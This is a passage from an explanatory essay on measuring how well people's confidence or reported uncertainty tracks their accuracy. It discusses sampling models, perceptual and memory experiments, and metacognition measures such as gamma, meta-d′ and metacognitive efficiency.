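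Now suppose she gets only one glimpse of a table. Her evidence supports 118, 120 and 122 cm with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, as before, but she can't inspect these probabilities directly. She can only draw possible lengths from the distribution, like slips of paper from a hat. Her estimate is the average of the draws, and her uncertainty comes from their spread. If her first two draws are both 120, she will feel certain for no good reason. With more draws, the average settles at 120 and the spread at the correct variance of 2, although she has learned nothing new about the table.

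After N draws, her expected squared error is (1 + 1/N) × v, so ten draws bring it within 10% of its final value. Her knowledge of her own uncertainty takes longer to settle. If the posterior is normal, a variance estimated from ten draws is typically off by 47%, and one estimated from a hundred draws is still off by 14%. For this case, the formula that Lengyel and colleagues derive reduces to

ρ = ceiling / √(1 + 2c/(N − 1)), where c = 1 + 1/ω².

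The length estimator's ω² is 0.64, so c is 2.56. With five draws, her correlation is 0.404/√2.28, or about 0.27. A weather ensemble's correlation would fall by the same proportion with five runs, for the same reason.

The full formula allows for any kurtosis:

ρ = [1 + 1/N + κc/N²] / √( [κ + 3 + (κ + 2)/ω² + (6 + 4/ω²)/N + (3 + 2/ω²)/N² + κc/N³] × [1 + c(κ/N + 2/(N − 1))] ).

If her posteriors have Laplace tails, then κ is 3 and five draws give 1.51/7.95 = 0.19. The table compares the two explanations for objects with v = 1 and v = 9. In the columns for gathering evidence, v is the variance after one glimpse, her errors are normal, and her hand slips have a variance of 1 cm².

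| Glimpses or draws | Gathering: mean squared error (cm²) | Gathering: ρ | Sampling: mean squared error (cm²) | Sampling: ρ, normal | Sampling: ρ, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.33 | 7.5 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 6.0 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 5.5 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 0.11 | 5.25 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 5.05 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

With Laplace tails, the sampling correlation dips and then rises as she takes more draws. With only two draws, an extreme one pulls her estimate off target and widens the spread, so error and reported uncertainty go up together. This effect fades quickly with more draws, and the correlation stays lower for a while because her estimate of the spread is still poor.

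Both explanations therefore allow a dip. Only sampling predicts that the correlation will keep rising after the errors stop shrinking. Gathering evidence can also raise the correlation, if the posterior starts with heavy tails and becomes closer to a normal distribution, but only while the errors are still shrinking.

### A dip and then a rise

Errors and reported uncertainty both fell as display time increased to about 133 ms, then stayed level. The correlation also fell at first and was lowest at 167 and 200 ms. It then rose quickly and levelled off at around 400 ms. Lengyel and colleagues concluded that people in this task use time mostly for sampling. They added that the two processes aren't exclusive, since sampling can begin as soon as there is any evidence. They also noted that other ways of gradually improving an approximate posterior might produce a similar curve.

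The pattern matches what sampling predicts, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The rise was significant across the display times after 133 ms (p < 0.037). Comparing the lowest points with the plateau gave a much stronger result (p < 0.0014), but picking out the lowest and highest parts of a curve and comparing them will tend to show a difference. The theory also concerns squared errors on a straight line, whereas the experiment measured absolute errors in angle, though the researchers expected this to make no qualitative difference.

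A bigger worry is that the correlation can rise without any change in self-knowledge. The derivation assumes that ω² is the same at every display time. If the length estimator's difficulties went from 2 and 8 to 1 and 9, her average error would stay the same but her ceiling would rise from 0.34 to 0.40. People may also have drawn the length of the stroke more consistently after a longer look, which would raise the correlation by reducing noise in the reports.

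The speed of sampling is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Lengyel and colleagues estimate that samples might arrive as often as every couple of milliseconds. At one independent draw every 2 ms, the length estimator would have 100 draws after 200 ms and 200 after 400 ms, and her correlation would rise from 0.394 to 0.399. With normal posteriors, no value of ω² makes this rise larger than about 0.01. Each person did roughly 350 trials at each display time, so chance alone moves the five-person average by about 0.02, which would hide an increase of 0.01. One independent draw every 20 ms would produce a larger rise, from 0.32 to 0.36. Samples could still arrive faster than that if successive ones were similar, because N is the effective number of independent samples.

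### The same experiment with a different question

Koblinger, a co-author of the 2015 paper, returned to the experiment with more data and a new hypothesis in a doctoral dissertation, *In search of uncertainty* (2024). Koblinger examined whether people's reports of uncertainty come from their perception of the line or from difficulty cues such as its contrast.

Early results favoured sampling over a model in which people average noisy readings of the true tilt. But the two models became much harder to tell apart once Koblinger allowed people to stop collecting samples before the display ended. The dissertation leaves open which model is right, so the 2015 paper's conclusion is less secure than it looked.

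In one version of the experiment, six people judged lines, and in the other, another six judged Gabor patches, which are blurred patches of stripes. Some items had zero contrast, so there was nothing to see. Koblinger then compared the participants with three simulated observers. One relied only on difficulty cues, another only on samples of the tilt, and the third combined the two.

To separate them, Koblinger grouped the trials in three ways and plotted average accuracy against average certainty for each group. If certainty matches accuracy, the points lie on a 45° line.

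- **By certainty.** An observer with a single sample and no cues can't tell a good trial from a bad one. Its certainty varies only through noise, so its confident trials are no more accurate than its unconfident ones and the line is flat.
- **By stimulus.** The same observer is more accurate on high-contrast lines but no more certain about them, so the line is vertical. As the samples accumulate, both this line and the one for certainty approach 45°. An observer that reads the contrast is close to 45° from the start.
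- **By certainty, with the effect of the stimulus removed.** Here the trials with the same contrast, number of items and display time are split into a more certain half and a less certain half. An observer that relies only on these cues has nothing to go on, so its two halves are equally accurate.

People behaved most like an observer that uses samples and either sees the cues imperfectly or ignores them. With lines, the slope for certainty rose significantly with display time (p = 0.012), while the fall in the slope for the stimulus just missed significance (p = 0.053). With Gabor patches, the slope for the stimulus fell significantly (p = 0.001), but the rise in the slope for certainty was not significant. The slopes were already fairly close to 45° at the shortest display times, so people either had several samples by then or were getting some help from cues.

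Koblinger rescaled the certainty reports to match accuracy on trials with long display times, which partly explains the closeness to 45° on those trials. The comparison within identical conditions is more informative. The table gives the average accuracy in each half, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1 and random guesses average 0.

| Trials | More certain half | Less certain half |
|---|---|---|
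| Lines, all trials | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Lines, without zero-contrast or zero-certainty trials | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Gabor patches, all trials | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Gabor patches, without zero-contrast or zero-certainty trials | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The second row corresponds to typical errors of about 8° and 15°, which is a substantial difference. Contrast, the number of items and display time can't explain it. The line's tilt might explain a little of it, because people's answers tended to lean away from vertical, especially with Gabor patches, and the grouping did not remove the effect of tilt.

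The second and fourth rows are included because Koblinger worried about attentional lapses. If people sometimes miss the item completely and say so, even a simulated observer that otherwise relies on cues will be more accurate in its more certain half. Leaving out the trials with zero certainty removes these cases, along with some in which the person was right to have no confidence. This removed about half of the difference in accuracy between the two halves, but the rest remained significant in both versions.

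Contrast also varied between items within a display, and people didn't know which item they would have to report. Their certainty still followed the contrast of the item they were asked about. They must have had some sense of how well they had seen each item, because a general feeling that the display had been clear or faint couldn't have produced this result.

Oddly, people also became less certain about zero-contrast items when the display lasted longer, even when the only item displayed was blank. Koblinger suggests that people start with a moderate expectation of how clear an item will be and need time to discover that they have no evidence.

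### The people who were left out

Of the six people who judged Gabor patches, Koblinger kept only those whose errors became significantly smaller as their reported certainty rose. This excluded two people, whose certainty and errors were almost uncorrelated.

The contrast in this experiment ranged from 0 to 100%, so a person who knew their own uncertainty would have had a clearly positive correlation. The two excluded participants may have lacked that knowledge, or they may not have learned to express it with the length of a stroke. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations, although extra practice with the strokes might have.

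Leaving out people who show no sign of judging their own uncertainty is reasonable in a study of how people make that judgment. But the results then can't be used to estimate how well people in general know when they are wrong, because an average over the remaining four would be too high.

### No change in difficulty

Leaving difficulty cues out of the experiment is a cleaner way to deal with them. Honig and colleagues used a colour-memory task that was the same on every trial. Twelve people saw coloured circles for a tenth of a second and reported one colour a second later. Any variation in how well they remembered it had to come from the colours or from the people themselves, and the colours explained almost none of the rank correlation of 0.31 between arc size and error.

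But a few recognised lapses could produce a correlation just as high. Suppose that a participant's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 20° on 95% of trials. On the other 5% she blinks, sees nothing, and picks a colour at random. She knows when this has happened and draws a wide arc, but on all other trials she draws the same narrow one. A random guess has a larger error than an ordinary answer 91% of the time, which makes her rank correlation

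√12 × (0.91 − 0.5) × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.31.

A person can get the same correlation as the average participant even if, on 19 trials out of 20, she has no idea whether her memory is good or bad.

Honig and colleagues saw this problem and compared several models of how people set the arc. All of the models allowed for lapses that people recognised:

- In the "Known" model, memory is better on some trials than others, and people know exactly how good it is each time.
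- In the "No Knowledge" model, memory varies in the same way, but people recognise only their lapses.
- In the "Limited" model, people can tell only whether their memory is above or below some threshold.
- In the fixed-precision model, memory is equally good on every trial that isn't a lapse.

The researchers fitted each model to part of the data and tested it on the rest. The Known model predicted people's answers best. The No Knowledge model was worse by 7.8 units of log-likelihood per person (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 15.1), the Limited model by 9.1, and the fixed-precision model by 19.4.

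These differences are small, but they support the idea that people know more about their memory than just when it has lapsed. Each person did about 645 trials of this kind, so the advantage over the No Knowledge model is roughly 0.012 nats per trial. Honig and colleagues also note that they didn't test models between Known and Limited, in which people have a rough but graded idea of how good their memory is.

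If the Known model is right, as its success suggests, a lack of self-knowledge does not explain why the correlation is only 0.31. The simulated people in this model know the quality of their memory perfectly, but their correlation is still far below one. This is partly because errors are random even when their expected size is known, and partly because the model adds noise to the choice of arc. But that noise may also reflect imperfect knowledge, because a person who misjudges their memory will produce similar arcs to a person who judges it well but draws the arc carelessly.

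Other sessions gave evidence that didn't depend on the arcs alone. In these, colours near one hue came up more often, and the participants learned this beforehand. Someone with a poor memory of a colour should rely more on what is common. Answers shifted towards the common hue by 3.1° on average, and they shifted more when the arc was wider. The rank correlation between arc size and shift was only 0.08, but the features of the display that the researchers checked could account for 0.01 at most. So people seem to use their uncertainty when they choose an answer, as well as when they report it afterwards. Lapses are a problem here too, because a model in which people relied on the common hue only when they had lapsed did only slightly worse than one in which they always took it into account.

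### Watching one's own performance

People can also judge their performance by monitoring it as they go. Locke, Mamassian and Landy (2020), in *Performance monitoring for sensorimotor confidence*, tested whether people do this or rely on cues about how hard the task is. Thirteen people used a computer mouse to follow an invisible target that moved unpredictably from side to side, inferring its position from a twinkling cloud of dots scattered around it. After ten seconds, they said whether they had tracked it better or worse than their own average.

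The size of the cloud varied in one session, and the steadiness of the target's motion varied in another. Everybody noticed the changes in cloud size, but the changes in steadiness were hard to identify. People who relied on difficulty cues should therefore have judged their own performance more accurately when the cloud size varied. Locke and colleagues measured sensitivity as the chance that a trial rated "better" had a smaller error than a trial rated "worse". Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The average was 0.68 in both sessions.

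This measure can be roughly converted to ρ. Suppose the length estimator sorts her estimates into two equal groups, and an estimate from the worse group has a 68% chance of having a larger error than one from the better group. If the errors in each group are normally distributed, the two variances differ by a factor of about 3.3, and her correlation is at most 0.32. But people in the tracking task could in principle have seen most of their error as it happened, so they had more room for improvement than she does.

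Locke and colleagues also checked whether people whose tracking varied more from trial to trial seemed more sensitive, since that variation would make good and bad trials easier to tell apart. They found no such effect, but thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest one.

A second experiment removed the deliberate changes in difficulty. Seven new participants, including one of the authors, tracked a target whose cloud size and steadiness never changed, for 6, 10 or 14 seconds. Their average sensitivity was again 0.68, and every one of them did better than chance. (The paper's discussion gives 0.64 for the first experiment and describes the second result as slightly better, but the results section gives 0.68 for both. About 64% of the judgements in the first experiment were correct, which may be where the other figure comes from.)

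Locke and colleagues consider their best evidence to be that errors near the end of a trial affected the ratings more than earlier ones. Cloud size is visible throughout the trial, so a person who used only that cue would have no reason to favour the last few seconds. The same pattern appeared when people couldn't predict how long the trial would last, so they weren't simply waiting for the end before paying attention. They were probably keeping track of their errors and forgetting the earlier ones.

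Cues could still contribute to this result. The target followed a random path, so it moved faster on some trials than others even with the same settings. Someone who remembered only how fast it had moved in the last few seconds could produce the same pattern without noticing any errors.

The errors were also visible on the screen, so an observer could have compared the cursor with the cloud and given similar ratings. Locke and colleagues accept that they couldn't separate what people saw from what they knew about their own movements. "Monitoring" therefore means something different here than in the memory task, where nothing on the screen showed how good a person's memory was.

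### Experiments that hide the result

Several experiments make it harder for people to see how well they did. In *Sensorimotor confidence for tracking eye movements* (2024), people followed a cloud of dots with their eyes and then rated their tracking in the same way. Their ratings were better than chance, although people are usually unaware of their eye movements. The task has no cursor to watch, but the image of the cloud may still slip from the centre of vision when the eyes fall behind, so the error isn't completely hidden.

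Fassold, Locke and Landy (2023), in *Feeling lucky?*, had people reach for a target with a hand they couldn't see and then rate their success on a continuous scale. They distinguish cues available before the movement (prospective), such as knowing that one's hand is generally unsteady, from cues that come from the movement itself (retrospective), such as feeling where the arm ended up. *Sensorimotor confidence during explicit motor adaptation* uses the same distinction, and its prospective cues include past experience, beliefs about one's own ability, and the position of the target and any obstacles.

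This adds to the contrast between difficulty cues and self-monitoring. A person who knows that they reach badly to the left has learned something about themselves, but they can use that knowledge without attending to the reach they have just made. Their reported uncertainty would correlate with their errors across targets, but the correlation would disappear if all the targets were in the same place.

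Confidence can also respond to things people haven't consciously noticed. When visual feedback misrepresents where the hand went, people gradually change their reaches without intending to, which psychologists call implicit adaptation. *Implicit adaptation's effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence* found that confidence fell when the feedback and the direction of the reach disagreed. This was expected when people rated how well they had hit the target, but it also happened when they rated how well they knew where their hand had gone, a judgment that didn't depend on the distance from the target.

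### How much removing the cues can settle

An experimenter can show that people don't need a particular cue, but not what they use instead, and there may always be another cue that nobody checked. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a cue has to be strong to matter. In the memory experiment, the cues the researchers checked produced correlations of about 0.01, so it would take a very different kind of cue to explain a correlation of 0.31.

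Using a cue is also not always a failure of self-knowledge. In *Continuous Evolution of Statistical Estimators for Optimal Decision-Making* (Saunders and Vijayakumar, 2012), people tried to catch a "butterfly" whose position they had to infer from 15 blurry clouds of dots, shown one after another along the forearm. They set the width of the net with their thumb and forefinger and scored if the average position of the clouds fell inside it. They chose wider nets when the clouds were more scattered, adding a little extra width for safety.

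Here the scatter is a difficulty cue that anyone can see, and a good statistician would use it too. If the clouds are scattered with a standard deviation of 15 mm, the average of 15 of them has a standard error of 15/√15, or 3.9 mm. Ignoring the scatter and relying on inner feelings would make the net worse. An agent that knows v perfectly has to use every useful cue, so the correlation can't distinguish an agent that reads cues from one that monitors itself.

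Lapses fall somewhere between the two. Nobody could identify a lapse from the question alone, so recognising one does count as knowledge of one's own processing. But this knowledge is crude, like that of a driver who notices falling asleep at the wheel but not getting tired. Results from Koblinger and from Honig and colleagues suggest that people have finer knowledge as well, though Koblinger's come from ten selected people and Honig and colleagues' rest on a small advantage in model fit.

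A better test would measure how good someone's perception or memory was on a trial without relying on their report or that trial's single error. Showing the same display several times can reveal the effects of the display, but not those of a passing loss of attention. Experimenters can influence attention directly, though. In *Confidence and insight into working memories are shaped by attention*, people memorised two coloured bars, and on some trials a signal during the delay indicated which one they would have to reproduce. They showed their confidence by drawing a wedge around their answer. The signal affected the size of their errors, but they could see it, so it was also a cue to the trial's difficulty.

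The paper also reports that recent performance shapes confidence. Attention often drifts slowly, so a bad trial may well follow other bad trials. Someone who widened their margins after a run of poor scores would then have a positive correlation, even if they paid no attention to how well they saw the latest question.

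## Does the same problem arise when answers are simply right or wrong?

Most experiments on confidence, and many tests of language models, use questions whose answers are either right or wrong, rather than estimates that can be off by different amounts. Difficulty affects the scores here too, but unlike with estimates, confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones even when every question is equally hard.

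### Which plank is longer?

Suppose a friend shows the length estimator two planks, one after the other, and asks which is longer. The planks always differ by half a centimetre, and the longer one is equally likely to come first or second. Her impression of the difference (second minus first), x, is correct on average but has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm. So x averages +0.5 when the second plank is longer and −0.5 when the first is. She answers "second" if x is above zero and "first" if it is below, so zero is her decision boundary.

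This is the standard model of signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate people's habit of favouring one answer from their ability to tell two things apart. *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* (Barrett, Dienes and Seth, 2013) defines the theory's measure of performance, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), as the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise, which makes d′ 1 in this example.

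Her friend can't observe x, but he can work out d′ from her answers. She says "second" on 69% of the trials where that is right and on 31% of those where it is wrong. In a standard normal distribution, 69% of values lie below 0.5 and 31% lie below −0.5. The gap between these two points is d′, which is 1. If she began to favour "second", giving that answer whenever x was above −0.5, the percentages would rise to 84% and 50%. The points would then be 1 and 0, so d′ would still be 1.

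With the boundary at zero, her chance of being right on a particular trial is

1 / (1 + e^(−d′|x|)),

where |x| is the distance of her impression from the boundary. If x is 0.1, she has a 52.5% chance of being right, and if x is 2, she has an 88% chance. She therefore has good reason to be more confident on some trials than on others, although every pair of planks is equally hard.

If the planks could instead differ by any amount and her friend asked how large the difference was, a larger x would change her estimate, but with normal noise of constant size, her posterior would have the same width every time. Her reported uncertainty would therefore be constant, so it could not correlate with squared error across estimates of equal difficulty.

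The right-or-wrong version of the identity ρ² = Var(u)/Var(e²), used earlier for eyewitnesses, gives the ceiling on the correlation between her confidence and being right. When d′ is 1, her chance of being right averages 0.69 and has a variance of 0.0144, while her answers, scored 1 or 0, have a variance of 0.213. The ceiling is √(0.0144/0.213), or 0.26. If her planks differed by a whole centimetre, d′ would be 2 and the ceiling would be 0.40. With right-or-wrong answers, the ceiling can therefore be above zero even when difficulty doesn't vary, but it depends on how hard the task is.

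### From gamma to meta-d′

The correlation between confidence and correctness, known as phi, is the simplest common measure, but memory researchers have often preferred the Goodman–Kruskal gamma. Gamma uses every pair of trials in which one answer was right, the other was wrong and the confidence ratings differed. It is the share of these pairs in which the right answer had the higher rating, minus the share in which the wrong answer did. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the ratings.

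Gamma depends on how readily a person gives high ratings. Suppose the length estimator says only "sure" or "unsure", and d′ is 1. If she says "sure" whenever x is more than 0.5 from the boundary, she does so for 72% of her right answers and 51% of her wrong ones, and gamma is 0.42. If she says "sure" only when x is more than 2 from the boundary, the figures are 9.7% and 2.0%, and gamma is 0.68. Gamma rises because she says "sure" less readily, even though her evidence is the same.

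The type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve deals with this by covering every possible threshold for "sure". "Type 2" refers to her judgement of her own answers, rather than of the planks. For each threshold, her friend plots the share of right answers that she rates "sure" against the share of wrong ones. A change in her caution moves her along the curve without changing it. The area under the curve is the chance that a random right answer has a higher rating than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 means her confidence is uninformative, and 1 means it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

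In theory the area removes the effect of caution, but Fleming and Lau point out that it still changes with d′ and with any tendency to favour one answer. The table shows the scores of a perfect judge, whose confidence exactly follows the chance of being right. On a continuous confidence scale without ties, as assumed here, gamma equals twice the area minus one.

| d′ | Answers right | Phi | Gamma | Area |
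|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 1.35 | 75% | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Meta-d′, a measure that Maniscalco and Lau introduced in 2012, takes this into account. It is the d′ that a perfect judge would need in order to produce the observed confidence ratings. For example, if the length estimator has a d′ of 2 but an area of only 0.71, the table shows that a perfect judge with a d′ of 1.35 would have the same area. Her meta-d′ is therefore about 1.35. (Researchers fit the whole curve rather than just its area.)

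Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives 0.67, which Fleming and Lau would call a metacognitive efficiency of 67%. On their reading, she lost a third of the evidence she used to choose a plank when she rated her confidence. A perfect judge has a ratio of 1 at any level of difficulty. Barrett and colleagues found that meta-d′ usually reflects the underlying model well and stays stable when people change their thresholds, but can become unstable in fairly extreme cases.

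For right-or-wrong answers, the ratio serves the same purpose as dividing by the ceiling does for estimates, and it is far easier to calculate. With estimates, the friend had to find both the variation in difficulty and the kurtosis. Here, d′ and the position of the boundary determine the perfect judge's whole curve if he assumes normal noise and a single level of difficulty, though both assumptions can fail.

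### Mixing easy and hard questions

*How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) gives an extreme example of the effect of mixed difficulty. Half of the pictures have zero contrast, so people can only guess, and the other half are so clear that everyone gets them right. Overall, 75% of the answers are right. Anyone can give low confidence to the blank pictures and high confidence to the clear ones, which produces an area of 0.83 and a phi of 0.58. A perfect judge who got 75% right at a single level of difficulty would score only 0.71 and 0.32. The ratio is distorted even more than the area, because no high-confidence answer is ever wrong, and no finite meta-d′ could produce that.

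Real experiments mix difficulties less drastically. They often use a staircase, which makes the task harder after a run of right answers and easier after a mistake. This keeps everyone at about the same accuracy, but the difficulty keeps changing. To measure the effect, Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed a 2010 experiment in which 31 people saw two brief displays of striped patches and said which contained a patch with higher contrast. They calculated each person's scores from the most common contrast alone (122 trials on average), then from that contrast and its two neighbours (320), and then from all 500 trials.

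People's d′ hardly differed between the three sets of trials, but their metacognitive scores rose as the range of contrasts widened. From the narrowest set to the widest, the area rose by 0.034, phi by 0.047, meta-d′ by 0.238 and the ratio by 0.178. The results were very similar with equal numbers of trials in each set.

Much of this increase can come from knowing which items are easy. Suppose that in the plank example, half of the pairs have a d′ of 1 and half have a d′ of 3, and the length estimator is a perfect judge who knows which pairs are easy. She gets 81% right, which corresponds to an overall d′ of 1.77. But her area is 0.81, which corresponds to a meta-d′ of about 2.1, so her ratio is about 1.2. If she doesn't know which pairs are easy and uses only the distance of x from the boundary, her ratio is about 1.02. Nearly all of the inflation in this example therefore comes from knowing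 the pair's difficulty, which another person could have told her. The same kind of cue raised the pooled correlation in the eyewitness studies.

Noise in the ratings can add to the effect. If a person judges the evidence well but rates it erratically, the erratic ratings lower meta-d′ but not d′. Mixing contrasts then acts like extra noise in the evidence, which reduces d′ by a larger share than meta-d′ and so raises the ratio. In a correction to the paper, Rahnev and Fleming say that this helps explain the rise in the ratio but not the rise in the area, phi or meta-d′ itself.

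Rahnev and Fleming also found more inflation in people whose contrasts had varied more, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.50. This is weaker support than it looks, because they measured inflation by subtracting the single-contrast score from the all-contrast score. The single-contrast score was itself lower in people whose contrasts had varied more, with correlations around −0.6, so subtracting it would produce a positive correlation even if variability had no effect on the all-contrast score.

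They advise using a single level of difficulty, or analysing each level separately and averaging the results. For estimates, the advice has to be the opposite. They add that no experiment can keep difficulty constant, because people learn and their attention drifts, so every score is probably a little inflated. But noticing these changes in oneself is a form of self-knowledge, so it seems odd to call a score inflated because it gives credit for that.

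### Seventeen measures compared

Researchers had mostly assumed that the ratio solved the problem of task difficulty. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025), Rahnev tested this and other assumptions for 17 measures, using six large datasets from the public Confidence Database. A good measure should be valid and precise, and give similar results when researchers repeat the test. It should not depend on how well people do the task, how confident they are in general, or whether they favour one answer.

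To test validity, Rahnev altered a small share of trials, lowering the confidence in right answers by one point and raising the confidence in wrong answers by one point. All 17 measures fell, as valid measures should. In a dataset of 70 people with 3,000 trials each, for example, the average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of the trials and to 0.72 when he altered 6%.

For task performance, he compared easy and hard trials in three datasets. One had 20 people with 2,800 trials each, and the other two had 466 and 484 people with 210 trials each. The table shows the results for some of the measures. The first column of numbers is the average change from hard to easy trials, in standard deviations, and the second is the change when he recoded the ratings to make people look more confident. The last column is the agreement between scores from different days, based on 400 trials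 per day, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Measure | Easier task | Higher confidence | Agreement between days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 | 0.71 |
| Area | 2.29 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Phi | 1.34 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Meta-d′ divided by d′ | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Gamma divided by expected gamma | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
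| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.29 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The first four measures depend heavily on performance. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ overcorrects, so people seem to have less self-knowledge on easy tasks. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ works much better, though it also overcorrects slightly. Rahnev built eight new measures on the same principle, including the ratio that uses gamma. Each compares an ordinary score with the score that signal detection theory predicts for a perfect judge.

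The last two measures come from models of how people form their confidence. Meta-noise is the random variation in a person's thresholds for each confidence rating, and meta-uncertainty is how unsure the person is about the noise in their own evidence. Meta-uncertainty seems the least affected by performance, but it was also much less precise than the other measures. Rahnev acknowledges that this comparison favours imprecise measures, because a change looks smaller when a measure has a lot of random variation.

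The two larger datasets covered a wide range of difficulties, split into an "easy" half and a "hard" half. Each half still mixed easier and harder trials, which could have inflated its scores. Favouring one answer had no clear effect on any measure, but only ten people took part in that test.

Agreement between days was only 0.42 for the ratio, even with 400 trials a day, which is a serious problem for comparing people. It was 0.71 for meta-d′ and 0.84 for d′, so meta-d′ may be more repeatable partly because it also measures how good people are at the task. Removing the effect of skill may leave little that is stable from one day to the next. Within a single experiment, the measures were fairly reliable with 100 or more trials, but not with 50. The ratio also becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero, and Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1.

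### Lucky guesses

The problem of performance takes another form in school tests, because students can get answers right by guessing. In *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021) imagine two students taking a ten-question test with four options per question. One knows two of the answers and the other knows six. Both know exactly which answers they know and give those their highest confidence ratings. They guess the rest and give each guess one of three low ratings at random.

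The weaker student gets two of his eight guesses right, so he has four right answers and six wrong ones. He is more confident in the two answers he knew than in any of the six wrong ones, which makes 12 pairs in his favour. His two lucky guesses form another 12 pairs with the wrong answers. On average, a third of these are ties, which gamma leaves out, and the other eight split evenly. His gamma is therefore about 12/20, or 0.6. The stronger student has seven right answers, only one of them a guess. She has 18 pairs in her favour and two that split evenly, for a gamma of 0.9. The weaker student therefore seems to have less self-knowledge, although both students' self-knowledge is perfect.

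Guessing can make students with higher scores seem better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Vuorre and Metcalfe first noticed this pattern in six sets of mathematics tests with four options per question, taken by New York schoolchildren and university students. It appeared in every set, with rank correlations between 0.26 and 0.46. A true link would matter to teachers, because students who can't tell what they don't know won't know what to revise. But in simulations where knowledge and self-knowledge were unrelated, guessing alone produced a similar relationship, and the observed one was not significantly stronger in any of the six sets.

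They then ran an experiment in which guessing was easy on some questions and nearly impossible on others. A hundred people answered 120 general-knowledge questions, choosing between two options on about half, selected at random, and typing their own answers to the rest. Average gamma was 0.78 for typed answers and 0.42 for two-option questions, though the same people answered both. The rank correlation between gamma and the share of right answers was 0.15 for typed answers and 0.28 for two-option questions. A regression confirmed that the relationship was stronger when people were given options.

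The simulation assumes that students either know an answer or pick one at random. An earlier study by Higham had cast doubt on this assumption, because people's least confident answers to five-option questions were right less than 20% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Vuorre and Metcalfe found no below-chance accuracy in their mathematics data. The least confident answers of the weakest third of students were right 24.6% of the time, almost exactly the 25% expected from guessing. But the figure for the strongest third was 40%, so these answers must often have involved partial knowledge. The estimated size of the bias therefore depends on a model that is too simple, although the direction of the bias is hard to dispute.

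Meta-d′ allows for lucky guesses on two-choice questions, but in its usual form it can't handle typed answers or questions with more than two options.

### Evidence with heavier tails

The assumption of a normal distribution matters here as well. In *On the assumptions behind metacognitive measurements*, Miyoshi, Sakamoto and Nishida (2022) replaced it with the logistic distribution, which looks similar but has heavier tails (excess kurtosis of 1.2).

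The heavier tails make strong evidence less convincing. Suppose the length estimator is right 69% of the time, as before, and her impression is four standard deviations from the boundary. If the noise is normal, her chance of being right is 98%. If it is logistic, the chance is only 83%, and it would stay at 83% however much more extreme her impression became, because large mistakes are fairly common. With logistic noise, her confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones as well as it could with normal noise. A researcher who assumes normal noise expects too much of her confidence and mistakes the shortfall for poor self-knowledge.

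Miyoshi and colleagues simulated 400,000 trials at each of three levels of accuracy, using logistic noise and perfect judges. The correct ratio was therefore 1 at every level.

| Answers right | Ratio, assuming normal noise | Ratio, assuming logistic noise |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 77% | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 89% | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the first row, someone using the usual analysis would conclude that these perfect judges lose about a quarter of their evidence when they rate their confidence. This error shrinks as the task gets easier, so a wrong assumption about shape makes the ratio depend partly on performance, which it is supposed to control for.

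The researchers then fitted both versions to 5,160 sets of answers from individual participants in real experiments. They excluded sets that a model couldn't fit or in which people did no better than chance. The average ratio across the rest was 0.95 with normal noise and 1.05 with logistic noise. Of the 3,552 sets usable with both versions, 399 had a ratio below 1 under the normal version and above 1 under the logistic version. The two versions also gave opposite results on whether people judge their own accuracy better or worse at high levels of confidence.

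The data didn't show clearly which shape was right. The model that fitted best most often was a logistic one in which people rate their confidence perfectly, and a normal model of the same kind came second. But each person completed few trials, which favours simple models, and Miyoshi and colleagues don't conclude that people's self-knowledge is perfect. They also looked for the effect of mixed difficulty and found no clear sign of it, but the experiments differed in many other ways that could easily have hidden it.

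Comparisons between people were much safer, because the ratios from the two versions correlated at 0.94. A person who scored well with one nearly always scored well with the other. A researcher can rank people, or compare two conditions, without knowing the shape of the noise. But the common claim that people typically use less evidence for their confidence than for their decisions is harder to defend, because it depends on whether the ratio is above or below 1.

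### The perfect judge's assumptions

Using the ratio also means assuming that the person is judging the same question as the experimenter. *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces* (Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming, 2026) considers people who have to choose between two options but also have other possibilities in mind. Suppose the evidence is 2 for the chosen option and 0 for the other, with noise and signal both equal to 1. With only those two options, the right level of confidence is 88%. If the person also considers eight other possibilities, each with evidence of 0, it falls to 45%.

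If the evidence for both permitted options increases by 1, the difference between them is still 2, so the choice is no more likely to be right. Someone considering only those two options should stay 88% confident, but the confidence of someone considering ten possibilities should rise from 45% to 65%. People's confidence does often rise when the total evidence increases. Psychologists have usually called this a bias, but Kozyra and colleagues show that it can be rational. It would still tend to lower the ratio, because confidence would change for reasons unrelated to accuracy on the experimenter's question.

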